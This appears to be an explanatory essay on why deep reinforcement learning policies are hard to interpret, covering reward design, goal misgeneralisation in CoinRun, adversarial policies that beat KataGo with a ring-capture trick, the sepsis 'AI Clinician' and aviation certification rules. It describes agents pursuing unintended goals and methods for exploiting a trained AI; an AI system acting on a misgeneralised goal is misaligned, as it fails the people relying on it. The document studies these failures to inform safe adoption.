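# Interpretability requirements for adopting deep reinforcement learning

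## How deep reinforcement learning works and why its policies are hard to read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning combines this with a neural network, a large formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used the combination in the early 1990s and came close to the strength of the best human players. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes later systems that learned to play Go and video games and to control robots. It also lists the weaknesses that came with the neural network: its decisions are hard to understand, it may fail in situations unlike those it was trained on, and an adversary can fool it. The makers of such a system can therefore tell a prospective adopter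 how often it succeeded in tests, but they usually cannot say what it will do in a situation nobody tested, or why.

### A vehicle that learns to reach a goal

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example in which a simulated vehicle with two independently driven wheels has to carry goods to a destination. The area contains one obstacle, which ends the mission if the vehicle hits it, and eight unsafe zones, where the goods are at risk. All the positions change at random between attempts. The vehicle has three rings of 16 range sensors, one ring each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, so it receives 48 readings at every time step. It then sets the speeds of its left and right wheels, each as a number between −1 and 1. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step.

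The situation at each step is called the state, and the pair of wheel speeds is the action. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. After every step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Here the reward is the distance the vehicle has just gained toward the goal, multiplied by a constant, minus 0.1 if it is inside an unsafe zone and minus 10 if it hits the obstacle. (The formula printed by Imrie and colleagues has a sign error. It subtracts a negative cost, so training on it literally would reward the vehicle for crashing.) The designers chose to penalize one collision as much as a hundred steps in an unsafe zone.

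The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real sensors often don't capture the full state. The vehicle's remaining energy, for example, is not among its 48 readings, so the policy can receive identical readings in two situations even though in one of them the vehicle no longer has enough energy to arrive. Researchers call such a problem partially observable.

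Training aims at the long-run total of the reward, the discounted return:

$$J_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward received $k$ steps after time $t$, and $K$ is the number of steps left. The choice of γ determines how much weight distant consequences get. With γ = 0.99, a crash penalty of 10 that lies 30 steps ahead counts as about 7.4 now; with γ = 0.9, it counts as about 0.4. The value function estimates the return to expect from a given state if the agent follows its policy. A second version, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. An action can lose reward at one step but lead to a state of higher value, as when a vehicle turns away from the goal to get around the obstacle.

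### What changes when the policy is a neural network

For a tiny problem, the policy can be a table with one row per state, and a person can look up any row. The vehicle has too many states for this. Even if each of its 48 sensors could report only "near" or "far", the table would need 2⁴⁸ rows, about 280 trillion. A neural network replaces the table with a calculation. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The network also produces an action for readings that never came up in training, though that action may not be sensible.

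Imrie and colleagues train two networks, a critic and an actor, using deep deterministic policy gradient. The critic learns the value function, which takes in the readings and a pair of wheel speeds and estimates the return that will follow. The actor is the policy, which takes in the readings and outputs the wheel speeds. Training adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the gap between its estimate and the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It adjusts the actor's weights towards speeds for which the critic estimates a higher return. Nobody supplies the correct action for a state or writes down a rule such as "slow down near the obstacle".

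The policy is opaque because its weights are hard to interpret, even in a modest-sized network. An actor with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 78,000 weights. An engineer can print every one of them, but none is labelled, each affects decisions about the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and the effect of changing one depends on what all the others do with the same input. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that these systems are opaque to the engineers and developers who build them as well as to the people who use them. Publishing the weights would not help. In 1,000 test runs, the trained vehicle reached its goal 60.2% of the time, just above the 60% safety requirement. Nobody can tell from the network what the failed runs had in common, so the team would have to study more runs to find out.

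### How a policy differs from a classifier

Many methods for explaining neural networks were first developed for classifiers, which assign a label to an input, such as "malignant" to a scan. A classifier learns from examples labeled with the right answer. A policy differs from a classifier in three ways that matter for understanding it.

A policy's actions change the situations it encounters next. A turn that is slightly too wide takes the vehicle to a spot it rarely visited in training, where its next action is less reliable, and errors can build up from there. Imrie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to call a single action in a single state safe or unsafe, and that engineers have to analyse whole sequences. A classifier's output can also affect what happens next, but only when people act on it, whereas a policy acts at every step. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*,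 recounts how a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was accurate, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, the same patients would have received less of the care that kept their risk low.

The reason for an action may also lie many steps ahead. When the vehicle turns left, a display of the sensors that most influenced the turn might highlight the obstacle, but it would leave out the route that the turn opens up and the zone that route avoids. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes known only at its end, so it is difficult to work out which actions over minutes or hours deserve the credit. People also struggle to explain their own skills of this kind.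 Vouros gives the classroom example of tying shoelaces, which is far easier to demonstrate than to describe.

Finally, the agent learns its goal from a reward that may be incomplete. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has successfully optimised its reward but always drives in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. The reward does not account for direction of travel. It also does not account for energy, although one safety requirement is that the vehicle arrive before its energy runs out. Only the discounting of later rewards encourages the vehicle to arrive quickly.

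A reward for driving on public roads can omit many more things that matter. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that at least 13 rewarded hints about how to drive as well as the outcomes people want. One such reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian room. Even with a better reward, an agent may stay competent in new situations but pursue a different goal from the one intended, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

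Lipton's essay gives a reason to take this last difference most seriously. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when a model's training objective doesn't fully reflect the real consequences of using it. If the score captured everything that mattered, a good score would be enough. Lipton was writing about supervised learning and set reinforcement learning aside, but the argument seems to apply more strongly to reinforcement learning because its objective is often a formula that a few engineers wrote by hand.

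### Readable, explained or proved

A buyer who asks for an "explainable" policy might receive any of three quite different things.

An interpretable policy is one that a person can follow directly. For the vehicle, it could be a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the obstacle less than 0.3 metres ahead?" that ends in a pair of wheel speeds. The rules may be bad, but because they directly control the vehicle, a person reading them has a fair chance of noticing.

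With a post hoc explanation, the trained network still makes the decisions, and a separate method explains them. The display of influential sensors is one example. These explanations can be plausible but wrong. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that explanations from most methods then available would at best be reliable for cases similar to the one explained and misleading about the model as a whole.

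Formal verification proves mathematically that the policy has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For example, it can prove that the network never drives both wheels forward when an obstacle is within 0.2 metres straight ahead. The proof holds whether or not anyone understands the network, and it does not make the network easier to understand. It also covers only the properties someone thought to check, so a vehicle proven to avoid obstacles may still drive only in reverse.

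*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a deep reinforcement learning policy (distillation) and then verifies properties of the tree, such as that it never loses at the video game Pong. The proof covers the system in use only if engineers deploy the tree itself. If they deploy the network and use the tree to explain it, the proof does not extend to the network, even when the tree has high fidelity, meaning that it closely matches the network. Saulières classifies both arrangements as interpretable policies.

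Other sources also disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* treats interpretability as a property of the model and explainability as something done to it from outside. Vouros defines interpretability as a system's ability to supply the content of an explanation, and explainability as its ability to present that content to a user. A supplier's claim that a system is "interpretable" therefore means very little unless the supplier also says which model a person can read and whether that model is the one in control.

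### Working out one action and reading the whole policy

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Simulatability can refer to the work needed for one output or to the size of the entire model, and the two can differ greatly. A decision tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million end points, but following a single case through it takes twenty comparisons. An investigator who wants to know why the vehicle turned left at a particular moment can follow that one case, but finding out whether the vehicle ever steers at the obstacle requires reading the whole tree. The 78,000-weight actor is not simulatable in either sense, because one action alone takes about 78,000 multiplications.

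So no type of model is inherently readable. Lipton notes that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. "Reasonable time" is a matter of judgement, although the limits of human attention leave less room for dispute than one might expect. Experiments with people can measure how well they manage either task. Readability also depends on the inputs, because a reader can make sense of a question about the distance to an obstacle but not one about the brightness of a single camera pixel.

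Even someone who can work out every action of a policy by hand must also know how the world responds to predict where the vehicle will end up. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* therefore argues that there is little point in applying the notion to a reinforcement learning system as a whole, and considers separately how readable its inputs, its model of the environment and the reward, and its decision rule are.

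### Who wants to understand, and for what

Developers of such a vehicle want to understand its inner workings so that they can find and correct faults before it leaves the laboratory. According to Vouros, operators need to know what the agent is trying to achieve and why it acts as it does in the current situation, so that they can judge when to trust it and when to take control. They often have only seconds to decide, and have little use for weights or activations. Regulators ask whether the system in general is safe enough to permit and who is responsible for an accident.

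Interpretability also matters to the people affected by a system's decisions, who did not choose the system and may never see it. A later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant, who wants the reasons in order to make a stronger application next time, or to contest the decision if it rests on a false premise. The earlier version says that contesting a decision requires reasoning clear enough that someone could show it to be false, and a way of changing the decision when they do. A pedestrian injured by an autonomous car is in a similar position, except that the decision is a sequence of steering commands and the pedestrian cannot try again for a better one.

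An explanation that serves one of these people can easily fail another. A map of the actor's internal activations might let a developer repair the vehicle but mean nothing to the operator. A one-sentence reason that helps the operator in the moment would be weak evidence for a regulator.

### Two research communities

Two groups of researchers study opaque policies. Research on explainable and interpretable reinforcement learning starts from the agent and its task. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers in this field and sorts them by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of steps, or a single action. Mechanistic interpretability starts from the network, however it was trained, and tries to work out what it computes from its weights and internal activations. Much of that work concerns networks that process images or language. A typical tool is the probe, a small model trained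 to read a chosen concept from the activations. For the vehicle, a probe could test whether the actor keeps track of the distance to the nearest unsafe zone. An intervention would alter those activations to see whether the steering changes. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* borrows a distinction that fits the two approaches fairly well, between functional understanding, which concerns goals and purposes, and mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts and causes. Language models are now a subject for both fields, because developers train them with reinforcement learning.

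## Whether opacity should limit use

People rely on many things they cannot explain, so a policy's opacity alone does not settle whether to use it. Some computer scientists would bar opaque models from decisions that can seriously harm people, at least where a readable model would perform as well. Several philosophers think this demand is misplaced. Part of the dispute depends on how trained policies fail, and the evidence on that is fairly good.

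### The case for a limit

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched its model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and its reader cannot tell which. Opacity may also buy very little. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. (COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. It is not a neural network.)

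Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would only require suppliers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin had never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but accepts that one might exist. Rudin also warns that too broad a mandate could drive companies away from useful work.

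Most of this evidence comes from predictions made from tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. Camera images have no such columns, so for a policy that steers from them, the performance lost by switching to a readable policy has to be measured task by task. That is a good objection to a general ban, but not to the weaker proposal. A buyer of the delivery vehicle could reasonably ask the supplier to train a decision tree for the same job and report how often each version reaches its destination.

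*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* argues that engineers should be able to inspect a policy before deployment, to check that its decisions rest on meaningful relations and not on accidental features of the training environment. It also claims that only more transparent systems can ensure verification and accountability, which seems too strong. A mathematical proof can verify a property of a network without anyone understanding the network, and a court can hold a company liable for a machine that nobody understands. Inspection still has an advantage over both, because a reader may notice a fault nobody thought to look for, such as a vehicle that always drives in reverse.

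*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) describes a system that makes so many small, rapid adjustments to a building's energy use that no person could review them, even afterwards. Designers could make it shut down and alert someone when a reading crosses a threshold, but the paper leaves open whether that is enough oversight or whether people should wait for something better. Whittlestone et al. expect economic pressure to favour not waiting. They also point out that a policy may keep learning after deployment, so the system in operation may no longer be the one people approved.

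Much of this applies equally to a readable controller. A human reviewer can't keep up with hundreds of decisions a minute, whatever produces them. But a person could study a readable controller's rules once, in advance, and then have less need to review its decisions one by one.

### The case against

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge medical AI by its tested accuracy, much as they judge drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to trust treatments that later turned out not to work. London thought regulators should limit each system to the tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate.

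The best reply to London is to accept the standard and ask what evidence would meet it. People come to trust a drug through trials, in which researchers give it to patients and observe the results. Recorded cases can be enough to test a classifier, but they are weak evidence about a policy because they show only the results of other people's actions, not the policy's. London's standard is therefore hard to meet for reinforcement learning in medicine, and the sepsis system described below did not meet it when it was published.

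The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 against treating interpretability as a goal in itself. People want it for other purposes, such as catching errors or avoiding discrimination, which they can often achieve more directly. For example, an auditor can compare a lending model's decisions for two groups to find out whether it treats them differently. The argument works well whenever the buyer can say what the concern is, but less well for faults nobody has anticipated. Engineers who write a reward function by hand are likely to introduce some faults of this kind.

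In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues suspected that people hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than they hold one another. Judges and doctors are opaque too, because the reasons they give leave out nearly everything that happened in their brains, and people sometimes make up their reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that it is unfair to demand more of machines than the sort of reasons people accept from one another.

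Machines do not fail the way people do, so our reliance on people whose decisions we cannot inspect is not a persuasive reason to rely on opaque machines. An employer who hires a driver has a fair idea of what tired or distracted drivers get wrong. A trained policy can fail where no competent person would, and a manufacturer that installs the same network in every vehicle installs the same flaw in all of them. These differences are a reason to ask for more evidence about the machine, though that evidence need not be an explanation.

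### Whether good results are enough

London's and Krishnan's arguments both rely heavily on testing, but two sets of experiments show that a policy can pass many tests and still have a serious fault.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. There is no other reward, so the reward was specified correctly. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps, the agent reached it competently. When the team then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

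A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how a score can wrongly suggest partial success. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

This is goal misgeneralisation, and Langosco and colleagues give it a formal definition that separates it from plain incompetence. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes in the new situation. One calculation gives the probability of that path if some goal-directed agent produced it, averaged over many possible goals. Another gives its probability if a mere "device" produced it, meaning a fixed rule with no goal, again averaged over many such rules. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new situation is low and, on average,

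$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

On a small grid, the test correctly classified paths that headed purposefully to the wrong square as goal-directed, and it classified random wandering as the work of a device. The calculation becomes intractable in anything complex, so the definition is more useful for clarifying the idea than for deciding whether to adopt a system.

The team also tried to identify the agent's goal. They mapped which parts of the picture most influenced the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The map suggested that the end wall mattered more than the coin but could not show whether the coin mattered at all. The team learned more by changing the game. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic, however, gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall.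 The actor, the network that chooses the agent's moves, had therefore learned a different goal from the critic, and both goals were wrong.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze game, the agent kept using location to find cheese until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. A designer also has to suspect that position matters before deciding to vary it.

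A different kind of failure occurred in Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when their experiments began. KataGo learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

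The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The team wrote a simple rule forbidding such passes and trained another opponent, which exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs beat both opponents easily. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

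Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The new version defended well against the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 65% of games against a December 2023 version at a superhuman setting.
- The team alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computing power, still won 81% of games at one superhuman setting.
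- They replaced the network with one of a different design, a vision transformer. It lost to ring attacks as well.

They think the programs still fail to represent ring shapes, which novices can quickly learn to watch for. They suspect this is because the programs learn only from games against themselves.

Good results are therefore enough to justify using a policy only in situations similar to those that produced them, and someone has to judge the similarity. For CoinRun, a single well-chosen test exposed the problem without anyone needing to understand the network. The Go results are more worrying, because training KataGo against known attacks largely stopped those attacks but not new ones. These results matter most where somebody gains by making the policy fail, which is usually not the case in a cooling plant.

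### Whether opacity is the main danger

The best-known medical example points to other dangers. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can destroy organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to recommend doses.

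The researchers divided the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions into four-hour blocks, each with 48 measurements. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar cases, which served as the states. The 25 actions combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The researchers counted how often each action had led from each state to each other state, set a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and calculated which action had the highest expected return in each state. The resulting policy is a table with 750 rows and no neural network, so none of its faults can come from one.

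The team could not ethically try the policy on patients just to see how it did. They estimated its value from patients whom doctors had already treated in their own way, using a method called importance sampling. It gives each patient's record a weight:

$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the patient's state in block $t$ and $a_t$ is the dose the doctor actually gave. The fraction compares how likely the AI policy and the doctors were to choose that dose. Records in which the doctor gave the dose the AI would have chosen count heavily. The team assumed that the AI gives its recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. A record can have 18 blocks, and if the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, each block in which the doctor departed from the recommendation makes the record's weight about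 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal.

On records from other hospitals, the AI policy had an estimated value of 84.5 and the doctors' treatment 56.9, on a scale from −100 to +100. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted that, in the published results, a policy of never giving intravenous fluids or vasopressors usually outscored the doctors by the same measure too.

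In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the "no drugs" score reflects only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They denied that the same bias inflates their own policy's score, because that policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This answers the charge that the policy scores well by withholding treatment, but it does not show that the few heavily weighted records are typical of sepsis patients.

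Other criticisms concern the program's four-hour time blocks and its reward. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The record may then show normal pressure alongside the drug, and the program could learn to give vasopressors to people who don't need them. Jeter and colleagues also object that the reward counts only survival, not blood pressure during treatment. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four-hour blocks are coarse, but they make a reasonable case for the reward, since trials have shown that treatments that improve short-term readings can worsen long-term survival.

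Some of the criticism was weaker because it relied on one patient and a model that differed from the original. Jeter and colleagues built their own version with one-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They then presented one patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure.

The reply also has a weakness. Its evidence that the policy avoids strange recommendations is that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. In the other 237 states, the policy recommends something that almost no one had done.

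The table is also hard to interpret, because although anyone can look up the dose in row 517, it is hard to picture the cluster of patients that row applies to, who resemble one another across 48 measurements. The 2018 paper called the recommendations clinically interpretable because, according to a separate statistical model, they depended mainly on sensible measurements. The researchers later agreed that this analysis does not explain the recommendation for an individual patient.

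A hospital whose only requirement was that a policy not use a neural network could have adopted this one with all its problems, which came from the data, the reward, the choice of states and the method of evaluation. Opacity would have made matters worse by removing one way to find such problems, but critics found these by reading about how the designers had set up the task.

### Opaque policies on working equipment

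Engineers have meanwhile put neural networks in control of real machinery. Whittlestone and colleagues count the cooling of Google's data centres among the first practical uses of deep reinforcement learning. In the system Google and DeepMind described in 2018, neural networks predict every five minutes how different settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the settings that use the least energy within a list of safety limits. The local control system rechecks each instruction before carrying it out, and operators can return to the ordinary controls at any time. Energy savings averaged about 30%. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues reported trials at two other commercial sites, with savings of about 9% and 13%.

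A tokamak needs faster control than a cooling system. It uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of extremely hot gas, or plasma, for fusion research. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues reported that a neural network policy had controlled the plasma in a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several configurations, including two separate plasmas at once. They had trained it entirely in a simulator. A conventional controller started each experiment and handed over to the policy at a set moment, and each experiment lasted a few seconds at most.

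No person could supervise a controller at that speed. The experiment was acceptable because a failure would normally only end a short run on a machine built for experiments. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems that includes work on controlling the company's much more powerful tokamak, SPARC. Losing control of the plasma in SPARC could do more damage, so the Lausanne result will not be enough on its own to justify using a similar controller there.

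The cooling operators could write down what was unsafe and had time to take over, and the operators in Lausanne could tolerate failure. Nobody gained confidence in these controllers by reading their weights.

### Four questions for an adopter

The cases above suggest an order in which to decide how much opacity a particular use can tolerate.

1. How bad is a failure? If it is cheap and reversible, ordinary testing and monitoring will do, and nobody needs to understand the network.
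2. Can someone write down what safe behaviour is, in terms of things the system measures? If so, engineers can try to prove that the policy keeps to it, or install a separate device that enforces it.
3. Can a person or device step in before harm occurs? This takes a warning sign, enough time, and something safe to switch to.
4. Will conditions differ from those in training? The more they differ, the less the test results are worth, and the more the adopter must rely on limits and supervision that do not depend on the policy.

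An adopter should not use an opaque policy when failure would be severe, nobody can specify safe behaviour, and nobody can intervene in time. A readable policy would be better, but the adopter would still need evidence that it works.

A failure in a data centre's cooling plant could overheat the servers and cost a lot of money, but it would rarely injure anyone. The risk of injury is higher when a plant serves a hospital's operating theatres. Engineers can write down most of what is unsafe as limits on temperature, pressure and how often a compressor may start. Temperatures usually take minutes to drift out of range, which leaves time for the old controller to take over automatically. Heat waves, new servers and ageing pumps will change operating conditions, so the plant should also fall back on the old controller when readings leave the range seen in training.

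Opacity is not a good reason to refuse this system. Automatic cut-offs, which Whittlestone and colleagues were unsure about, are probably enough because the main danger is overheating and the sensors measure temperature directly. The cut-offs would not catch a policy that slowly wears out the compressors unless someone had also set a limit for wear.

The case for using an opaque system is much weaker when it doses sepsis patients, because failure can kill. Doctors can write down some limits, such as a maximum dose, and *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards to check the AI Clinician against. But nobody can write down the right dose for each patient, since even the best blood pressure target is uncertain.

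A doctor who sees each recommendation has time to reject it, but may not know which ones to reject. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls this a "mysterious oracle dilemma" because a system meant to improve on current practice must sometimes disagree with doctors, who cannot easily tell a better idea from a dangerous one if they are given no reason for it. An accurate explanation would help them tell the difference.

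Conditions will also differ, because hospitals vary and treatment habits change. The records also omit things that influenced the original doctors, such as how ill a patient looked. For these reasons, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends treating most such outputs as hypotheses and keeping a clinician involved in decisions. A hospital should therefore not let such a system set doses by itself. The system could offer doctors recommendations within fixed dose limits, as part of a trial that compares patient outcomes with and without them. This trial would be necessary even if the system's policy were readable.

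## What laws and safety standards require

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices, cars and high-risk AI in Europe ask for evidence that a system does its task within stated limits, and for information that particular people need to do their jobs. No major regime in these areas requires anyone to understand what a network's weights compute. Few of the regulators' documents deal with reinforcement learning directly. Aviation authorities have written the most detailed rules about explanation, although much of this material is still guidance or draft.

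### Aviation: who needs to know what

Aviation software standards assume that engineers write down what a program must do and then trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this tracing fails for neural networks because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The share of the code that tests exercise, a standard measure of thoroughness, also stops being useful. Every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test can score 100%.

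The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out an alternative in a concept paper on machine learning. Its second version, Issue 02, appeared in March 2024. The paper is not law, but EASA can refer to it when telling an individual applicant what to prove. It sorts systems by how much authority they have:

- **Level 1, assistance.** The system improves what a person perceives (1A) or helps the person choose what to do (1B). The person carries out every action.
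- **Level 2, teaming.** The system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees all of them and can override any. At 2A it works to a fixed division of tasks, while at 2B person and system can change the division as they go.
- **Level 3, advanced automation.** The system has full authority. A person monitors it remotely and can step in (3A), or nobody does (3B).

A program that suggests a diversion route to a pilot is Level 1B, while a policy that moves the controls itself is Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely someone watches it. Issue 02 sets objectives only for Levels 1 and 2.

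EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It sets out the applicant's tasks in 19 objectives, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19.

The first nine serve engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The applicant lists these people, works out what each needs to know, and documents the methods that will provide it. The methods EASA gives as illustrations, such as maps of the image regions that most influenced an output, come mainly from image recognition.

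Six of the nine concern monitoring and records more than reasons. The system should indicate its confidence in each output, check that its inputs and outputs stay within the limits the applicant has specified, and record what happened. Each is harder for a policy than it sounds. The delivery vehicle's network outputs two wheel speeds and no measure of confidence, so its designers would have to add one. The input check should cover the distribution of the inputs as well as their range, which matters for failures like the one in CoinRun. A coin in the middle of a level is a familiar object in a familiar kind of picture, so only a monitor that tracked where coins usually appear would flag it as unusual.

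The record must let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. If the weights are fixed and the policy involves no randomness, investigators can also replay each decision exactly and test how the policy responds to altered inputs. They would then know what the policy did, but would still have to work out why it did it.

The other ten objectives concern pilots, air traffic controllers and other users. Explanations should be clear, and relevant enough for the user to judge whether an action is appropriate. They might cover the system's goal, the factors it weighed, its sources of data, or a trade-off between cost and risk. An experienced pilot may want less detail than a novice, and anyone in an emergency needs less than usual. A crew should receive notice before the system lowers the landing gear, for example, because this changes how the aircraft flies.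 In a time-critical situation, the explanation can wait until afterwards. Users should also receive warnings of unsafe operating conditions early enough to act, and training in how to respond.

How much explanation users need depends on the system's level. For a 1A system, the existing rules for cockpit design are enough. From 1B to 3A, users need explanations to decide, cooperate or override. At 3B there is no user, so this need disappears. The systems with the most authority therefore don't have to provide explanations to anyone during operation, and all confidence in them has to come from what engineers and authorities establish beforehand. For this reason, EASA expects the explanation requirements for engineers and authorities to apply at every level and to depend mainly on how dangerous a failure would be.

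Regulators can keep a learned component out of the most dangerous functions even if its behaviour is well explained. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. For aircraft, EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at grade C or below, and unsupervised learning, which works from unlabelled data, at grade D. It left reinforcement learning for a later version of its guidance.

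### Reinforcement learning in the European drafts

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications*, a 2024 paper on air transport, concluded that existing rules offered no adequate way to show that such an application complies. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. The proposal did not change this, because it covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

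The next version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit knowledge, and Level 3 applications. EASA (2026) released it in June. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the draft's opening chapters, EASA still distinguishes two kinds of explanation, one for users and one for engineers, certifiers and investigators. It accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and asks applicants to state the system's operating conditions and manage the remaining uncertainty.

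For Level 3, the draft says a person may supervise remotely and intervene when the system raises an alert, or an independent automatic system may take over the supervisor's role. The draft also introduces credit for benefits, under which an applicant who can show that a system makes operations safer overall could work to an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic.

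Extending Issue 02 to reinforcement learning would take more than a wider definition, because much of the evidence it calls for is about data sets. The applicant is expected to show that the data are correct, complete and representative. An agent trained in a simulator produces its own data by acting, so the applicant would have to show that the simulator behaves like the real world and that training included the situations that matter. This evidence would still not reveal a bad reward, because the vehicle that always drives in reverse could have trained in a perfect simulator on an ideal mix of situations. A useful standard would therefore also require designers to explain how they know that the reward reflects the safety requirements. Imrie and colleagues include this question in AMLAS-RL, their method for arguing that a trained policy is safe.

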